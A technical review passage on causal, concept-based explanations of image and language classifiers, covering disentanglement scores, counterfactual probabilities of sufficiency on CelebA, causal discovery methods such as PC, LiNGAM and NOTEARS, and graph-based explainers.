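When the true factors are known, researchers can measure how well a method recovers them. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs learned factors with true ones so that the correlations are as high as possible, then averages those correlations. The DCI score measures whether each learned factor predicts exactly one true factor and whether exactly one learned factor predicts each true factor. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

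| Experiment | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues: 5 artificial factors, 40 values of the side variable | MCC | above 0.95 |
| Rajendran and colleagues: 4 concepts among 8 artificial factors, nonlinear generator | MCC | 0.87 |
| Leemann and colleagues: VAE on images, two factors correlated | DCI | 0.50 as trained, 0.64 after DMA |
| Leemann and colleagues: classifier on images, no correlation | DCI | 0.65 with ICA, 0.37 with DMA |
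| Leemann and colleagues: classifier on images, two factors correlated | DCI | 0.31 with ICA, 0.39 with DMA |

In the first experiment, Khemakhem and colleagues drew factors from normal distributions that changed from one segment of the data to the next, and used a neural network to mix them. An ordinary VAE and two variants, none of which used the side variable, failed to recover the factors. Rajendran and colleagues used random mixtures of normal distributions and built the filtered datasets according to their own definition. Both experiments confirm that the methods work when the assumptions hold, which is a much easier test than recovering factors from photographs.

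The MCC can also be high when the learned factors are quite mixed. Two normal factors rotated by 45° are as mixed as they can be, yet each still has a correlation of 0.71 with a true factor, so the MCC is 0.71. A 30° rotation would give 0.87, the MCC that Rajendran and colleagues report. They also report an $R^2$ of 0.94 for the same experiment. If this measures how well a linear formula predicts the true values from all the learned ones, as it usually does, a pure rotation would score 1. The method therefore seems to have found the space of the four concepts more accurately than the concepts themselves.

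The image experiments use Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn images of objects in a room, with six known factors such as shape, size and the colours of the floor and background. Leemann and colleagues resampled the images so that two factors were correlated, trained four types of VAE, then searched their latent spaces for better directions. DMA gave the best result in 11 of the 12 combinations of VAE and correlated pair, but lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.56 in the other.

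The classifier scores are the most relevant to explaining an existing network, and they are low when the factors are correlated. This may be partly because the class depended on only four of the six factors, each divided into just two groups. The task does not require the network to preserve floor colour or size, but the DCI score counts both, and the theorems assume that the activations contain all six factors.

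## What do arrows between concepts add?

When a dataset has concept labels, researchers don't have to recover the concepts from pixels. CelebA's labels, for example, record whether each person is young, has grey hair or wears glasses. But they don't show how these properties influence each other, which matters for some questions. To work out whether a network would still have predicted "young" if the woman in a photograph had been old, someone has to decide whether her hair would have turned grey as well.

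Bjøru and colleagues make this decision with a structural causal model over the concepts. Together with the generator $g$ and the network $f$, it gives one joint distribution:

$$p(u,w,c,x,\hat y)=p(u)\,p(w)\,p(c\mid u)\;\mathbf 1[x=g(c,w)]\;\mathbf 1[\hat y=f(x)].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. Only the noise terms $u$ and the leftover factors $w$ are random, and they determine everything else.

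### A counterfactual in three steps

One of the networks that Bjøru and colleagues explain predicts whether a person is young. In their concept graph, age has arrows to grey hair and glasses, and gender has an arrow to grey hair. The equation for grey hair is a set of fixed rules, and each person's noise term selects one of them:

| Rule | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Never grey | 0.774 |
| Grey if old and male | 0.151 |
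| Grey if old | 0.071 |
| Grey if old or male | 0.003 |
| Always grey | 0.001 |

Take a young woman without grey hair. What would her hair have been like, had she been old?

1. Infer the noise. She doesn't have grey hair, so she can't follow the last rule. We divide the other four shares by 0.999 so that they add up to 1 again.
2. Set the concept. Her age becomes "old".
3. Recompute the descendants. Of the four remaining rules, "grey if old" and "grey if old or male" now give her grey hair. The probability is $(0.071+0.003)/0.999 = 0.074$.

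The same steps apply to glasses, while her gender does not change. The generator then produces a picture for each combination of hair and glasses, with the leftover factors fixed, and the network classifies each picture.

For a young man without grey hair, the same calculation gives 0.223. The first step matters most for unusual people. A young man who already has grey hair must follow one of the last two rules, so he would certainly have grey hair if he were old. If we knew nothing about his hair and set his age to old, his probability of having grey hair would be only 0.226.

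### Probability of sufficiency

The score that Bjøru and colleagues report is the probability of sufficiency. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it for a cause $A$ and an effect $B$, both binary, as

$$\mathrm{PS}=P(B_{do(A=1)}=1\mid A=0,\,B=0).$$

In medicine, this is the probability that a healthy person who avoided some exposure would have become ill if exposed. For a network, the effect is a change of prediction. Let $A$ be the concept we change, $D$ its descendants and $R$ the remaining concepts. For a picture $x$ with concepts $c=(a,d,r)$ and leftover factors $w$, the probability that setting $A$ to $a'$ changes the prediction to $\hat y'$ is

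$$\sum_{d'}P\big(D_{do(A=a')}=d'\mid c\big)\;\mathbf 1\big[f(g(a',d',r,w))=\hat y'\big].$$

The first factor comes from the concept model and the second from the generator and the network. The score for a group of pictures is the average over those pictures.

If $A$ has no descendants, the sum has a single term, which is 0 or 1. The score for a group is the share of pictures whose prediction changes after the edit, and it doesn't depend on the arrows between concepts. Among people the network predicted to be young, adding grey hair changed the prediction for 31.8% of those without it, while adding glasses changed it for 0.2%. The effect of grey hair was larger for men (58.0%) than for women (18.1%). A user could obtain these results without drawing any arrows, though the results depend heavily on the generator.

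### What the arrows changed

The arrows matter only when the changed concept has descendants. Bjøru and colleagues report three such cases. In each, they compare their full model with one that treats all concepts as independent, so that only the chosen concept changes.

| Change | Independent concepts | Full model | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one woman old | 0.0 | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 |
| Make everyone predicted young old | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 |
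| Add makeup to young women rated unattractive | 0.353 | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 |

The woman in the first row is young, and the network predicted this correctly. When the generator aged her face and changed nothing else, the network still predicted "young". When it also added grey hair, glasses or both, the network predicted "old". The score is therefore the probability that she would have had grey hair, glasses or both. Under the rules above, she has a 7.4% chance of grey hair. If hair and glasses respond to age independently, the score of 12.1% implies a chance of about 5% that she would have worn glasses.

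This example clearly shows an effect that changing concepts one by one would miss, but such cases are rare. In the second row, ageing alone changed the prediction for 96.6% of the faces that were both labelled and predicted young. Grey hair or glasses could make the difference only for the remaining 3.4%, a group that includes the woman in the first row. The arrows raised the overall score by 0.6 percentage points.

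The graph makes a larger difference for makeup. For the network that rates attractiveness, the concept graph has arrows from makeup to a pointy nose and arched eyebrows. The labels describe how a face looks, so makeup can plausibly change both. Among the young women whom the network rated unattractive and who lacked a pointy nose, adding one alone changed the rating in 35.0% of cases. The full model sometimes adds a pointy nose along with the makeup, which helps explain its higher score.

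### Why a graph and data give only bounds

To get the bounds in the table, Bjøru and colleagues kept the graph and the data but dropped their chosen rules. A yes-or-no concept with two yes-or-no parents can follow 16 different rules. The data on grey hair supply four numbers, one for each combination of age and sex. In the model above, 0.1% of young women, 0.4% of young men, 7.5% of old women and 22.6% of old men have grey hair. Many mixtures of the 16 rules produce exactly these shares but imply different things about what would have happened to a particular woman.

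In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl (2013) use an example about parties to illustrate the problem. Bob goes to 90% of the parties Ann attends and 10% of those she misses. Neither came to tonight's party, and we want to know whether Bob would have come if Ann had.

If Bob misses Ann's parties only because of things like illness, the answer is 90%. But perhaps he misses them only when he is angry with her, in which case he does the opposite of whatever she does. Tonight he did the same as Ann, so he isn't angry, and the answer is 100%. The arrow from Ann to Bob and the attendance records are the same in both cases.

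Tian and Pearl derive the exact limits. Write $p_1$ for the probability of the effect when the cause is present and $p_0$ for its probability when the cause is absent. If nothing confounds the two, then

$$\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{1-p_0}\;\le\;\mathrm{PS}\;\le\;\frac{\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)}{1-p_0}.$$

For Bob, the limits are 0.889 and 1. For the young woman's grey hair, $p_1=0.075$ and $p_0=0.001$, so the limits are 0.074 and 0.075. They are close together because hardly any young women in the data have grey hair. The limits can also be useless. If half of all young people and half of all old people wore glasses, the limits would be 0 and 1, because age might have no effect on whether anyone wears glasses, or changing it might switch everyone between wearing them and not.

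The lower bound is the exact answer if the cause never prevents the effect. Bjøru and colleagues excluded rules under which people lose their grey hair with age, so all five rules they allow for grey hair meet this condition. This is presumably why the full model's answer for the woman, 0.121, equals the lower bound.

Full equations therefore add a single answer for a particular person, but the extra precision comes from Bjøru and colleagues' choice to exclude 11 of the rules, not from data. The shares of the remaining five rules must add up to 1 and match four observed rates, which leaves only one solution. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that for rare observations, two full models could fit the same data and give opposite explanations, each with certainty.

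A user who isn't confident enough to choose one model can exclude only the implausible rules and report an interval. Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas (2020) provide the basis for such calculations in *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks*, where they show that the data impose linear constraints on the probabilities of the noise terms. Their method gives a single value when these constraints determine the answer and exact bounds when they don't.

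Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, had already combined a causal graph over named image factors with an image classifier. They noticed the same ambiguity, that different ways of turning noise into a category give different counterfactuals, so they skip the first of the three steps and draw new values for all the descendants of the changed factor. For the woman above, this means ignoring that she had neither grey hair nor glasses when young, which gives 0.137 instead of 0.121. They also found no image generator that met their requirements, so they tested the method on a synthetic dataset in which they could look up a picture for every combination of factors.

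Another way to get full equations is to assume a simple form for them, such as a linear function plus normally distributed noise. Bjøru and colleagues place *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) in this group. In that study's test of a CelebA attractiveness classifier, one intervention that included pale skin changed 18% of the predictions, and 94% of those changes were from unattractive to attractive.

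The bounds cover uncertainty about the equations but not about the graph. In all three rows of the table, the answer for independent concepts lies outside the interval. Suppose people wear makeup to formal events, where the lighting also makes noses look pointier. Makeup and pointy noses would then correlate through a common cause, and adding makeup would not change the nose. If adding makeup did not change the eyebrows either, the correct score would be 0.353, below the interval's lower bound of 0.401.

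### Direct and total effects

The two models in the table also estimate different effects of a concept. The full model estimates the total effect, which includes influence through other concepts, while the model with independent concepts estimates the direct effect, with the other concepts held fixed. For the woman who becomes old, the direct effect on the prediction is 0 and the total effect is 0.121.

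The rest doesn't have to equal the indirect effect, which is the change in the prediction if she kept her young face but got the hair and glasses of her older self. Suppose the network predicts "old" only when an older face appears together with grey hair or glasses. Then changing only the face has no effect, and neither does changing only the hair and glasses, but changing all three has an effect of 0.121.

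*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) states that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In this example, the reverse change makes the old woman's face young but keeps her old-age hair and glasses. This lowers the probability of "old" by 0.121. The indirect effect is 0, so the total effect is $0-(-0.121)=0.121$. Rountree and colleagues handle such interactions in their wrapper network with a separate term in the total effect, and they train the network so that the concepts' contributions are additive.

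Bjøru and colleagues prefer total effects because direct effects depend on which concepts are listed. If age is the only concept, its whole effect on the picture is direct. If grey hair and glasses are added to the list, part of the effect becomes indirect. If the list contained every visible feature, age would have no direct effect. The total effect is the same in all three cases if each model is correct.

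This is a good reason to report total effects, but they can't replace direct ones. In the earlier example where sky causes planes, the total effect of sky on the prediction was 0.8, even though the network didn't use the sky. To know what the network responds to, a reader needs the direct effect and the list of concepts held fixed.

Total effects are more useful for finding discrimination through proxies. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) cites an online shop that set prices according to how close customers lived to competitors' stores. Because the algorithm didn't use income, the direct effect of income on price would be zero, even though poorer customers tended to live further away and paid more.

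LEWIS, a method by Galhotra and colleagues, is the other main forerunner of Bjøru and colleagues' framework. It computes probabilities of sufficiency and necessity for algorithms that use tabular data. The probability of necessity is the chance that a positive decision would have been negative without the cause. Table columns, such as savings or credit history, usually already have a meaning, so LEWIS needs a causal graph but no image generator.

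### The assumptions behind the CelebA numbers

*Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery* (Ankan and Textor, 2025) describes using data to detect missing or superfluous arrows and domain knowledge to choose their direction. Bjøru and colleagues' graphs follow the same approach, and for CelebA the domain knowledge came from a language model or from the designers. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) criticises methods that treat language models as perfect experts, because the models hallucinate and their answers can depend on the order of the options. It proposes repeating the same question with the options shuffled to filter out unreliable answers, though a consistent answer could still be wrong.

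One of the arrows goes from gender to smiling. Bjøru and colleagues doubt that gender affects smiling directly, but they can defend the arrow if it stands for an indirect route, such as social expectations that lead women to smile more. If the correlation instead comes from how the photographs were selected, they would remove the arrow or add the selection to the model. The picture data look the same either way, but changing a person's gender in the model changes the probability of a smile only if the arrow is there.

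They made such a correction when they treated age and gender as independent. This matters less for the results above than it might seem, because both properties are known for every face, and making someone old doesn't change their gender, regardless of why the two correlate.

More seriously, the same selection may have affected grey hair. The rules imply that 77% of people would never go grey. Bjøru and colleagues attribute this to the small number of grey-haired people in CelebA, and suggest that a designer could choose more realistic rates. If half of all old women had grey hair, the woman's score would rise from 0.12 to about 0.5, with the same photograph, generator and network. So this score depends at least as much on beliefs about ageing as on the network.

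The generator is a further source of error, because Bjøru and colleagues use the whole original photograph as the leftover factors. They train the generator so that concept classifiers detect the new concepts in the edited picture, and so that editing that picture back recovers the original. The second requirement could lead the generator to keep traces of what it was supposed to replace. For example, the label "not grey" doesn't distinguish brown hair from blond, so the generator can recover the original colour only if the edited picture still contains some information about it. The network might respond to such traces even if a person can't see them.

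The binary age label is also a problem because every generated face looks either typically young or typically old. A person who is nearly old can therefore come out looking younger even when the label stays at "young". If the edit was meant to change only the nose, the explanation would attribute to the nose a change of prediction caused by the change in apparent age. Bjøru and colleagues assume that this effect is negligible for the faces they chose, but expect the assumption to fail more generally. One could measure the error by regenerating each face with no concepts changed, as in the removal test on clothes. They also mention that the poor quality of the grey-haired pictures may have contributed to some changes of prediction.

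Nobody knows the true values of these scores, because no photographs exist of the same woman in a world where she was born decades earlier. So the comparison with independent concepts shows how much the arrows change the scores, but not whether they make them more accurate. Galhotra and colleagues could check their estimates against true scores on an artificial table of loan applicants, because they had written its equations. The estimates were close. The researchers then changed the equations so that being older sometimes hurt an applicant, which violates the assumption that the cause never prevents the effect. The error stayed below 5% as long as the violation was moderate. The experiment didn't test what happens when an arrow is wrong. It also didn't involve an image generator, which is another possible source of error.

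## Can data show which concept graph is right?

The three graphs for plane shape and sky fit the pictures equally well but give different answers. For the classifier that uses only shape, the total effect of sky on the prediction is 0.8 if sky causes shape, and 0 if shape causes sky or a hidden common cause produces both. The shares of pictures can't settle the direction of an arrow between the two, because any joint distribution splits both ways:

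$$P(\text{shape},\text{sky}) = P(\text{shape})\,P(\text{sky}\mid\text{shape}) = P(\text{sky})\,P(\text{shape}\mid\text{sky}).$$

A hidden common cause can produce the same shares. A photographer might toss a coin to choose between an airfield and an indoor studio. If the shape and the sky then each independently match the location with probability 0.947, they agree with each other in $0.947^2 + 0.053^2$, or 90%, of the pictures.

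More pictures would give better estimates of the shares, but all three graphs would still fit. An experiment could help choose between them. If scenes were assigned by coin flip to have sky in view or not, the share of pictures with planes would differ between the two groups only if sky causes planes.

*Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) warns that someone could use a wrong graph to conceal an algorithm's bias. For example, a company whose network rejects applicants with grey hair could leave out the arrow from age to grey hair, then report that age has hardly any effect.

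### What the data can settle

Two graphs over the same variables are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences, including those that hold only once we know the values of other variables. The graphs shape → sky and sky → shape are equivalent because neither implies any independence.

With three concepts, the data can sometimes show the direction of the arrows. Suppose that daylight and a lit lamp each appear in half of all pictures of a room, independently, and that either makes the room bright. Among the bright pictures, all of those with the lamp off have daylight, but only half of those with the lamp on do. Daylight and lamp are therefore dependent among bright pictures, though independent overall. This pattern fits arrows from both into "bright". If "bright" caused the other two, or stood between them in a chain, they would generally be dependent overall and independent once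 we knew the brightness.

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses this kind of pattern:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove a link if its two variables are independent, either overall or given some set of the others.
3. If two unlinked variables share a neighbour, and they became independent without conditioning on it, point both arrows at the neighbour.
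4. Direct any other link for which the opposite direction would create a cycle or a further pattern of this kind.

PC leaves the remaining links undirected. It assumes that there are no cycles or hidden common causes. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from a missing arrow, not from a coincidence in the numbers.

Faithfulness can fail when we include a network's prediction among the variables. The shape classifier's output always equals the shape, so once we know either one, the other can't vary and is independent of the sky. PC would remove the sky's links to both and leave it unconnected, although the sky agrees with the shape in 90% of pictures. An analyst can prevent this by not conditioning on the prediction when testing links between concepts.

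### Choosing a direction by assumption

LiNGAM, short for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, makes stronger assumptions to determine the direction of every arrow. Each variable must be a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise that isn't normally distributed, and there can be no cycles or hidden common causes. Suppose $B := A + U$, where $A$ and $U$ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If we reverse the arrow, the best linear equation is $A = B/2 + R$, with the remainder $R = (A-U)/2$. As in independent component analysis, the sum and difference of two such variables are dependent, so $R$ depends on $B$ and we can reject the reversed arrow. If $A$ and $U$ were normally distributed, both directions would fit.

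NOTEARS turns the search for a graph into a smooth optimisation problem. In its original linear form, it looks for a matrix $W$ of arrow weights that predicts each of $d$ variables from its parents with a small squared error and few arrows, subject to

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(e^{W\circ W}\big) - d = 0,$$

where $W \circ W$ squares each entry. The left side is zero exactly when the arrows form no cycle. With two variables it equals $2\cosh(w_{12}w_{21}) - 2$, which is zero only if at least one of the two arrows is missing.

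NOTEARS also assumes no hidden common causes, and the squared error identifies the direction only under further conditions, such as equal noise variances. For example, if $B := A + U$ and $A$ and $U$ each have variance 1, the graph $A \to B$ has a total error of 1 + 1 = 2, while $B \to A$ has 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so NOTEARS selects the correct graph. Recording $A$ in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its variance to 100. The errors become 101 and 52, so NOTEARS reverses the arrow.

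None of these methods gives a direction for the arrow between plane and sky. PC leaves the link undirected. LiNGAM's equations fit neither direction, because a yes-or-no concept isn't a weighted sum plus independent noise. NOTEARS gives both directions the same error, 0.34. Swapping the columns for shape and sky leaves the table of shares unchanged, so no procedure that treats the columns alike can use the table to choose a direction. If the photographer's choice causes both concepts, an arrow between them is wrong in either direction.

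### An explainer built on a given graph

DiConStruct, the method of Moreira and colleagues, takes a concept graph as input and trains an explainer to imitate an existing classifier. One part of the explainer is a network that predicts a noise term $u_k$ for each concept from the input. The other part computes the concepts in the order of the arrows:

$$\hat c_k = \sigma\Big(b_k + \ell(u_k) + \sum_{j \in \mathrm{PA}_k} w_{jk}\,\ell(\hat c_j)\Big), \qquad \ell(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

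Here $\hat c_k$ is the estimated probability that concept $k$ is present, $b_k$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the inverse of $\ell$. A similar equation without a noise term gives the explainer's version of the prediction. In the global variant, the weights $w_{jk}$ are the same for every input. In the local variant, another network computes them for each input from the noise terms and the score of the classifier being explained.

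To measure a concept's influence, Moreira and colleagues set it to a high or low value and record the change in the prediction. They call this the total concept effect and describe it with the usual three counterfactual steps, but they keep all the other concepts fixed in the last step, so it is a direct effect in the sense used earlier. An accurate explainer of the shape classifier would assign sky an effect of about zero in all three graphs, including the one in which sky's total effect is 0.8.

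The graph can show an influence that the scores leave out. In one online purchase, the absence of a good customer history made several signs of fraud more likely, and these affected the prediction. The graph shows this route, but the score for customer history counts only its direct arrow to the prediction.

### Fidelity doesn't pick the graph

Moreira and colleagues compared graphs from PC, LiNGAM and NOTEARS with one in which every concept points to the prediction and no arrows connect the concepts. They used a network that recognises warblers among 11,788 bird photographs and two classifiers of fraud in an online retailer's transactions, one of them a neural network. With four versions of the explainer and 50 training settings for each combination, they trained 2,400 explainers. Fidelity is 100% minus the average absolute difference between the explainer's score and the classifier's. For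 the two neural networks, the test results without the penalty for dependent noise terms were:

| Graph | Birds, local | Fraud, local | Birds, global | Fraud, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM | 98.79% | 99.40% | 93.88% | 96.41% |
| NOTEARS | 98.73% | 99.08% | 94.30% | 96.62% |
| PC | 98.37% | 99.27% | 92.84% | 96.06% |
| No arrows between concepts | 98.58% | 99.37% | 93.76% | 96.37% |

For the local variant, the differences between graphs are smaller than the standard deviations, which are 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points for birds and 0.4 to 0.5 for fraud. The order of the graphs can also change. Adding the penalty for dependent noise terms moved the PC graph from the lowest fidelity on birds to the highest, at 98.83%.

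The local variant can achieve high fidelity with almost any graph, because its weights can depend on the very score it has to reproduce. Suppose that only sky has an arrow to the prediction. The explainer can still match the shape classifier by choosing the weight

$$w = \frac{\ell(\hat y)}{\ell(\hat c_{\text{sky}})},$$

provided that $\hat c_{\text{sky}}$ isn't exactly 0.5. The weighted sum is then $\ell(\hat y)$, whatever sky has to do with the classifier. We don't know whether the trained explainers do this, but Moreira and colleagues attribute the local variant's advantage to its access to the score. An ordinary network that they trained only to imitate the classifier, without this access, reached 96.33% on birds and 97.86% on fraud.

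The global variant has no such access, so its fidelity is better evidence about which concepts the classifier uses. But it is still weak evidence about the arrows between them, because the noise terms come from the input image. The explainer can therefore estimate each concept directly from the image and give the arrows a weight of zero.

Explainers with similar fidelity can give different explanations. For the local variant on birds, the effect of adding a concept varied much more from image to image under the PC graph than under the LiNGAM graph (average variance 0.20 against 0.08). Some of this difference may come from the training settings rather than the graph. In the fraud data, Moreira and colleagues show two explainers with no arrows between concepts. In one, each concept has nearly the same effect on every transaction, while in the other the effects vary widely between transactions.

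### A graph of how a language model reads a text

Researchers who study a language model's own reading of a text can run experiments that a collector of photographs can't, because they can change the text and ask the model again. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues use this to build their graphs, in which the text affects the concepts and the concepts affect the prediction. Their method has four steps:

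1. The language model classifies a set of texts, and its answers replace the true labels.
2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, then records which classes each concept supports in each text. With three diseases, a concept has $2^3 = 8$ possible values, from supporting none of them to supporting all.
3. The model rewrites the texts to produce combinations of concepts that are rare in the original data.
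4. A discovery algorithm called σ-CG, which allows cycles, draws the graph from the enlarged data.

The third step produces "counterfactual chains". In the paper's example, a patient has a headache that gets worse in the light, and the model takes sensitivity to light as evidence for migraine. The program prompts the model to weaken that evidence, and the model rewrites the text to say instead that the headache began this morning. The program keeps the new text if sensitivity to light no longer supports migraine and no more than one or two other concepts have changed. Otherwise the model gets up to five more attempts. The next rewrite starts from the accepted text. Each chain runs for 11 rounds, with one attempted change per concept in each round.

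Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested three models on three tasks: diagnosing 1,448 synthetic patient descriptions, classifying 2,096 film reviews as positive or negative, and choosing the better of two answers to a question from Reddit (395 examples). They drew one graph per model for each of the first two tasks. For the third, they drew a separate graph for each question they analysed, because a good answer about food has little in common with one about programming.

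They have no true graph to compare with, so they test whether a variable's parents predict it better than other sets of concepts do. For the model's final answer, the accuracies were:

| Model | Diagnosis: parents / other sets | Film reviews: parents / other sets | Choosing answers: parents / other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.78 |
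| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.62 |

The parents do better in all nine cases, but the comparison favours them. The researchers exclude every set that contains all the parents and average over the rest, some of which contain fewer concepts. If a graph made every concept a parent of the answer, the parents would be compared only with sets that leave out some concepts.

The test also can't show the direction of an arrow between concepts, because effects predict their causes too. Sky and plane shape predict each other equally well, so an arrow in either direction would pass.

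Another test is whether the graphs stop changing as the chains grow. The graphs for Gemini and Qwen on the first two tasks did, while those for GPT-OSS continued to differ by a few arrows. This suggests that the enlarged data are enough for the algorithm to settle on an answer for at least two of the models. But stability doesn't show that the answer is right, because an algorithm that always made the same mistake would be just as stable.

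The rule for accepting rewrites may remove evidence of real arrows. Suppose the model's reading of "fever" influences its reading of three other symptoms. Removing the fever from a text would then change all three, and the program would reject the rewrite. The rule helps catch careless edits, but it can't distinguish them from strong causal influence.

The results on diagnosis support the choice of concepts. All three models proposed fever, facial pressure, nasal congestion and light sensitivity, and two added fatigue. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues report that these match the symptoms in the causal graph used to generate the synthetic texts. They interpret differences between the models' arrows as different patterns of reasoning. That may be right, but errors in causal discovery could also produce these differences.

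There is also direct evidence that the concepts are incomplete. When the researchers swapped the order of the two Reddit answers, the model's choice changed in more than 30% of cases. They used both orders to balance the data, but none of the concepts they list describes an answer's position, so the text affects the prediction by a route missing from the graph.

### Asking a model for the arrows

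Background knowledge can sometimes settle the direction of an arrow when the data can't. Most people would reject an arrow from plane to sky without needing statistics, because the sky is still there when the plane has gone. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, get such knowledge from a language model. They first run greedy equivalence search, which adds and then removes arrows to improve a statistical score. It leaves a link undirected if both directions fit the data equally well. For each undirected link, they give the language model relevant documents and ask whether changing the first concept would change the second, changing the second would change the first, or neither. They ask ten times and use the most common answer.

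They tested this on data from known graphs, mostly 10,000 samples each from standard networks in the research literature. The number of wrong arrows was:

| Known graph | True arrows | Wrong, data only | Wrong, with language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
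| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

In the Sachs network, whenever two variables cause a third, an arrow also connects the two causes. The network therefore has no pattern like that of daylight and lamp, and even perfect data would leave all 17 links undirected. The 17 wrong arrows in the Sachs row are thus consistent with an algorithm that found every link correctly.

The language model made 17 corrections, 10 of them on Sachs. But these graphs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. For Sachs, the researchers also provided the documents, apparently including the paper that published the network. The test shows that the method can use written knowledge about a well-studied system. It is much weaker evidence that the method would work on a new list of concepts that nobody has drawn a graph for.

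Komanduri and Wu (2026), in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling*, get the graph from a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, rather than from statistics. They give the model a single image with a description and prompt it to name about five concepts, add two or three that would change as a result, and draw the arrows. The same model then proposes interventions and lists what else would change. For example, if the weather turns from rainy to sunny, a person's wet hair should become dry. An image generator then edits the picture to match.

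Komanduri and Wu tried this on 150 images of faces and everyday scenes. A vision-language model checked the edited pictures against the list of expected changes and found on average 81% of the expected values, compared with 77% and 71% for two other editing methods. The edits also altered the pictures less. But the list comes from the proposed graph, so if the graph wrongly had an arrow from weather to hair colour, a picture with the wrong hair colour would count as a success. The score therefore measures how well the generator follows the graph, and the study doesn't compare the graphs with true ones.

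### Networks that compute along a graph

Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, object to explainers such as DiConStruct because an explainer can match a network's output without working the same way, so they build the graph into the classifier instead. Their network predicts each concept from its parents and a code computed from the image, and the final class is another variable in the graph. If a user sets a concept, the network recomputes everything downstream, so it needs no separate explainer. However, this method requires a new network and can't explain an existing one.

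The network can learn its arrows during training. Dominici and colleagues set each possible arrow's starting weight to the uncertainty about one concept given the other, then train with a penalty on cycles similar to the one in NOTEARS. For plane and sky, the starting weight is 0.469 bits in both directions, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The researchers also trained versions with a fixed graph from a discovery algorithm. On CelebA, average accuracy over all labels was 78.2% with the learned graph and 78.4% with the discovered one, a difference too small to favor either graph.

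Two of the CelebA examples suggest that the learned directions can vary. In one, the network predicts "wearing lipstick" from "attractive". In the other, setting "wearing lipstick" turns an unattractive person into an attractive one. Lipstick can't be both a cause and an effect of attractiveness in a graph without cycles, so the examples presumably come from different graphs.

The network of De Felice and colleagues is similar but uses a graph supplied from outside. It computes each concept as a weighted sum of its parents, with weights that a second network sets for each image. De Felice and colleagues prove that this design can approximate any function of the input, whatever the graph. The argument is much like the one for DiConStruct's local variant, since the second network can set the weights of all parents but one to zero and adjust the remaining weight to produce the required value.

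This theorem weakens one of their own arguments. They report about the same accuracy with the learned graph as with the true one, and take this as further support for the learned graph. But if the design can fit the data with any graph, a wrong graph could also give about the same accuracy.

The built-in graph guarantees that changing one concept has no effect on another if the user has fixed at least one concept on every path from the first to the second. Dominici and colleagues confirmed this on four datasets, where the remaining effect was exactly zero. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, where every concept feeds directly into the prediction, about 98% of the effect remained on CelebA.

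However, the guarantee covers the concept variables but not the parts of the image they describe. De Felice and colleagues built a hiring example in which attractiveness affects the decision only through a variable called "qualified". Once they fixed that variable, switching "attractive" on or off had no effect. But the weights in the equation for the decision still come from the photograph, so an attractive face could influence the decision through them.

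Their experiment with coloured digits shows that the choice of graph can matter. In training, all odd digits were green. The discovery algorithm linked colour to parity, and the language model correctly removed the link. When the researchers made the even digits green instead, their network still failed, like all the others, because the part that reads the image had learned to rely on colour. The better graph helped only after someone corrected the network's prediction of which digit the image showed. Parity accuracy then rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model they tested.

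Dominici and colleagues don't claim that their graph describes the world. They note that a network could predict heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking, although smoking causes lung cancer. De Felice and colleagues do want the graph to match the world. In their example of what can go wrong otherwise, a network computes the risk of lung cancer from both smoking and coughing. Setting "cough" to "no" can lower the network's prediction, but taking cough medicine doesn't change a patient's risk.

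## Do estimated effects match the truth on images with a known generator?

Researchers who make their own images can change one concept, keep everything else the same, and run the network on both versions. This gives the concept's true effect, which they can compare with an estimate. Goyal and colleagues published such tests in 2019. The generators they used are now out of date, but they measured effects on a classifier, whereas many later tests only compare images.

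### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues use the usual chain from concepts to image to prediction, and allow for hidden common causes of the concepts. For a yes-or-no concept $C_1$, the general form of the causal concept effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C_1=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C_1=0)],\qquad X=g(C_1,\dots,C_k,W).$$

The intervention replaces the value of $C_1$ after the values of all the other concepts have been set. Those values therefore stay the same, even if $C_1$ would normally influence them, so the result is a direct effect as defined earlier.

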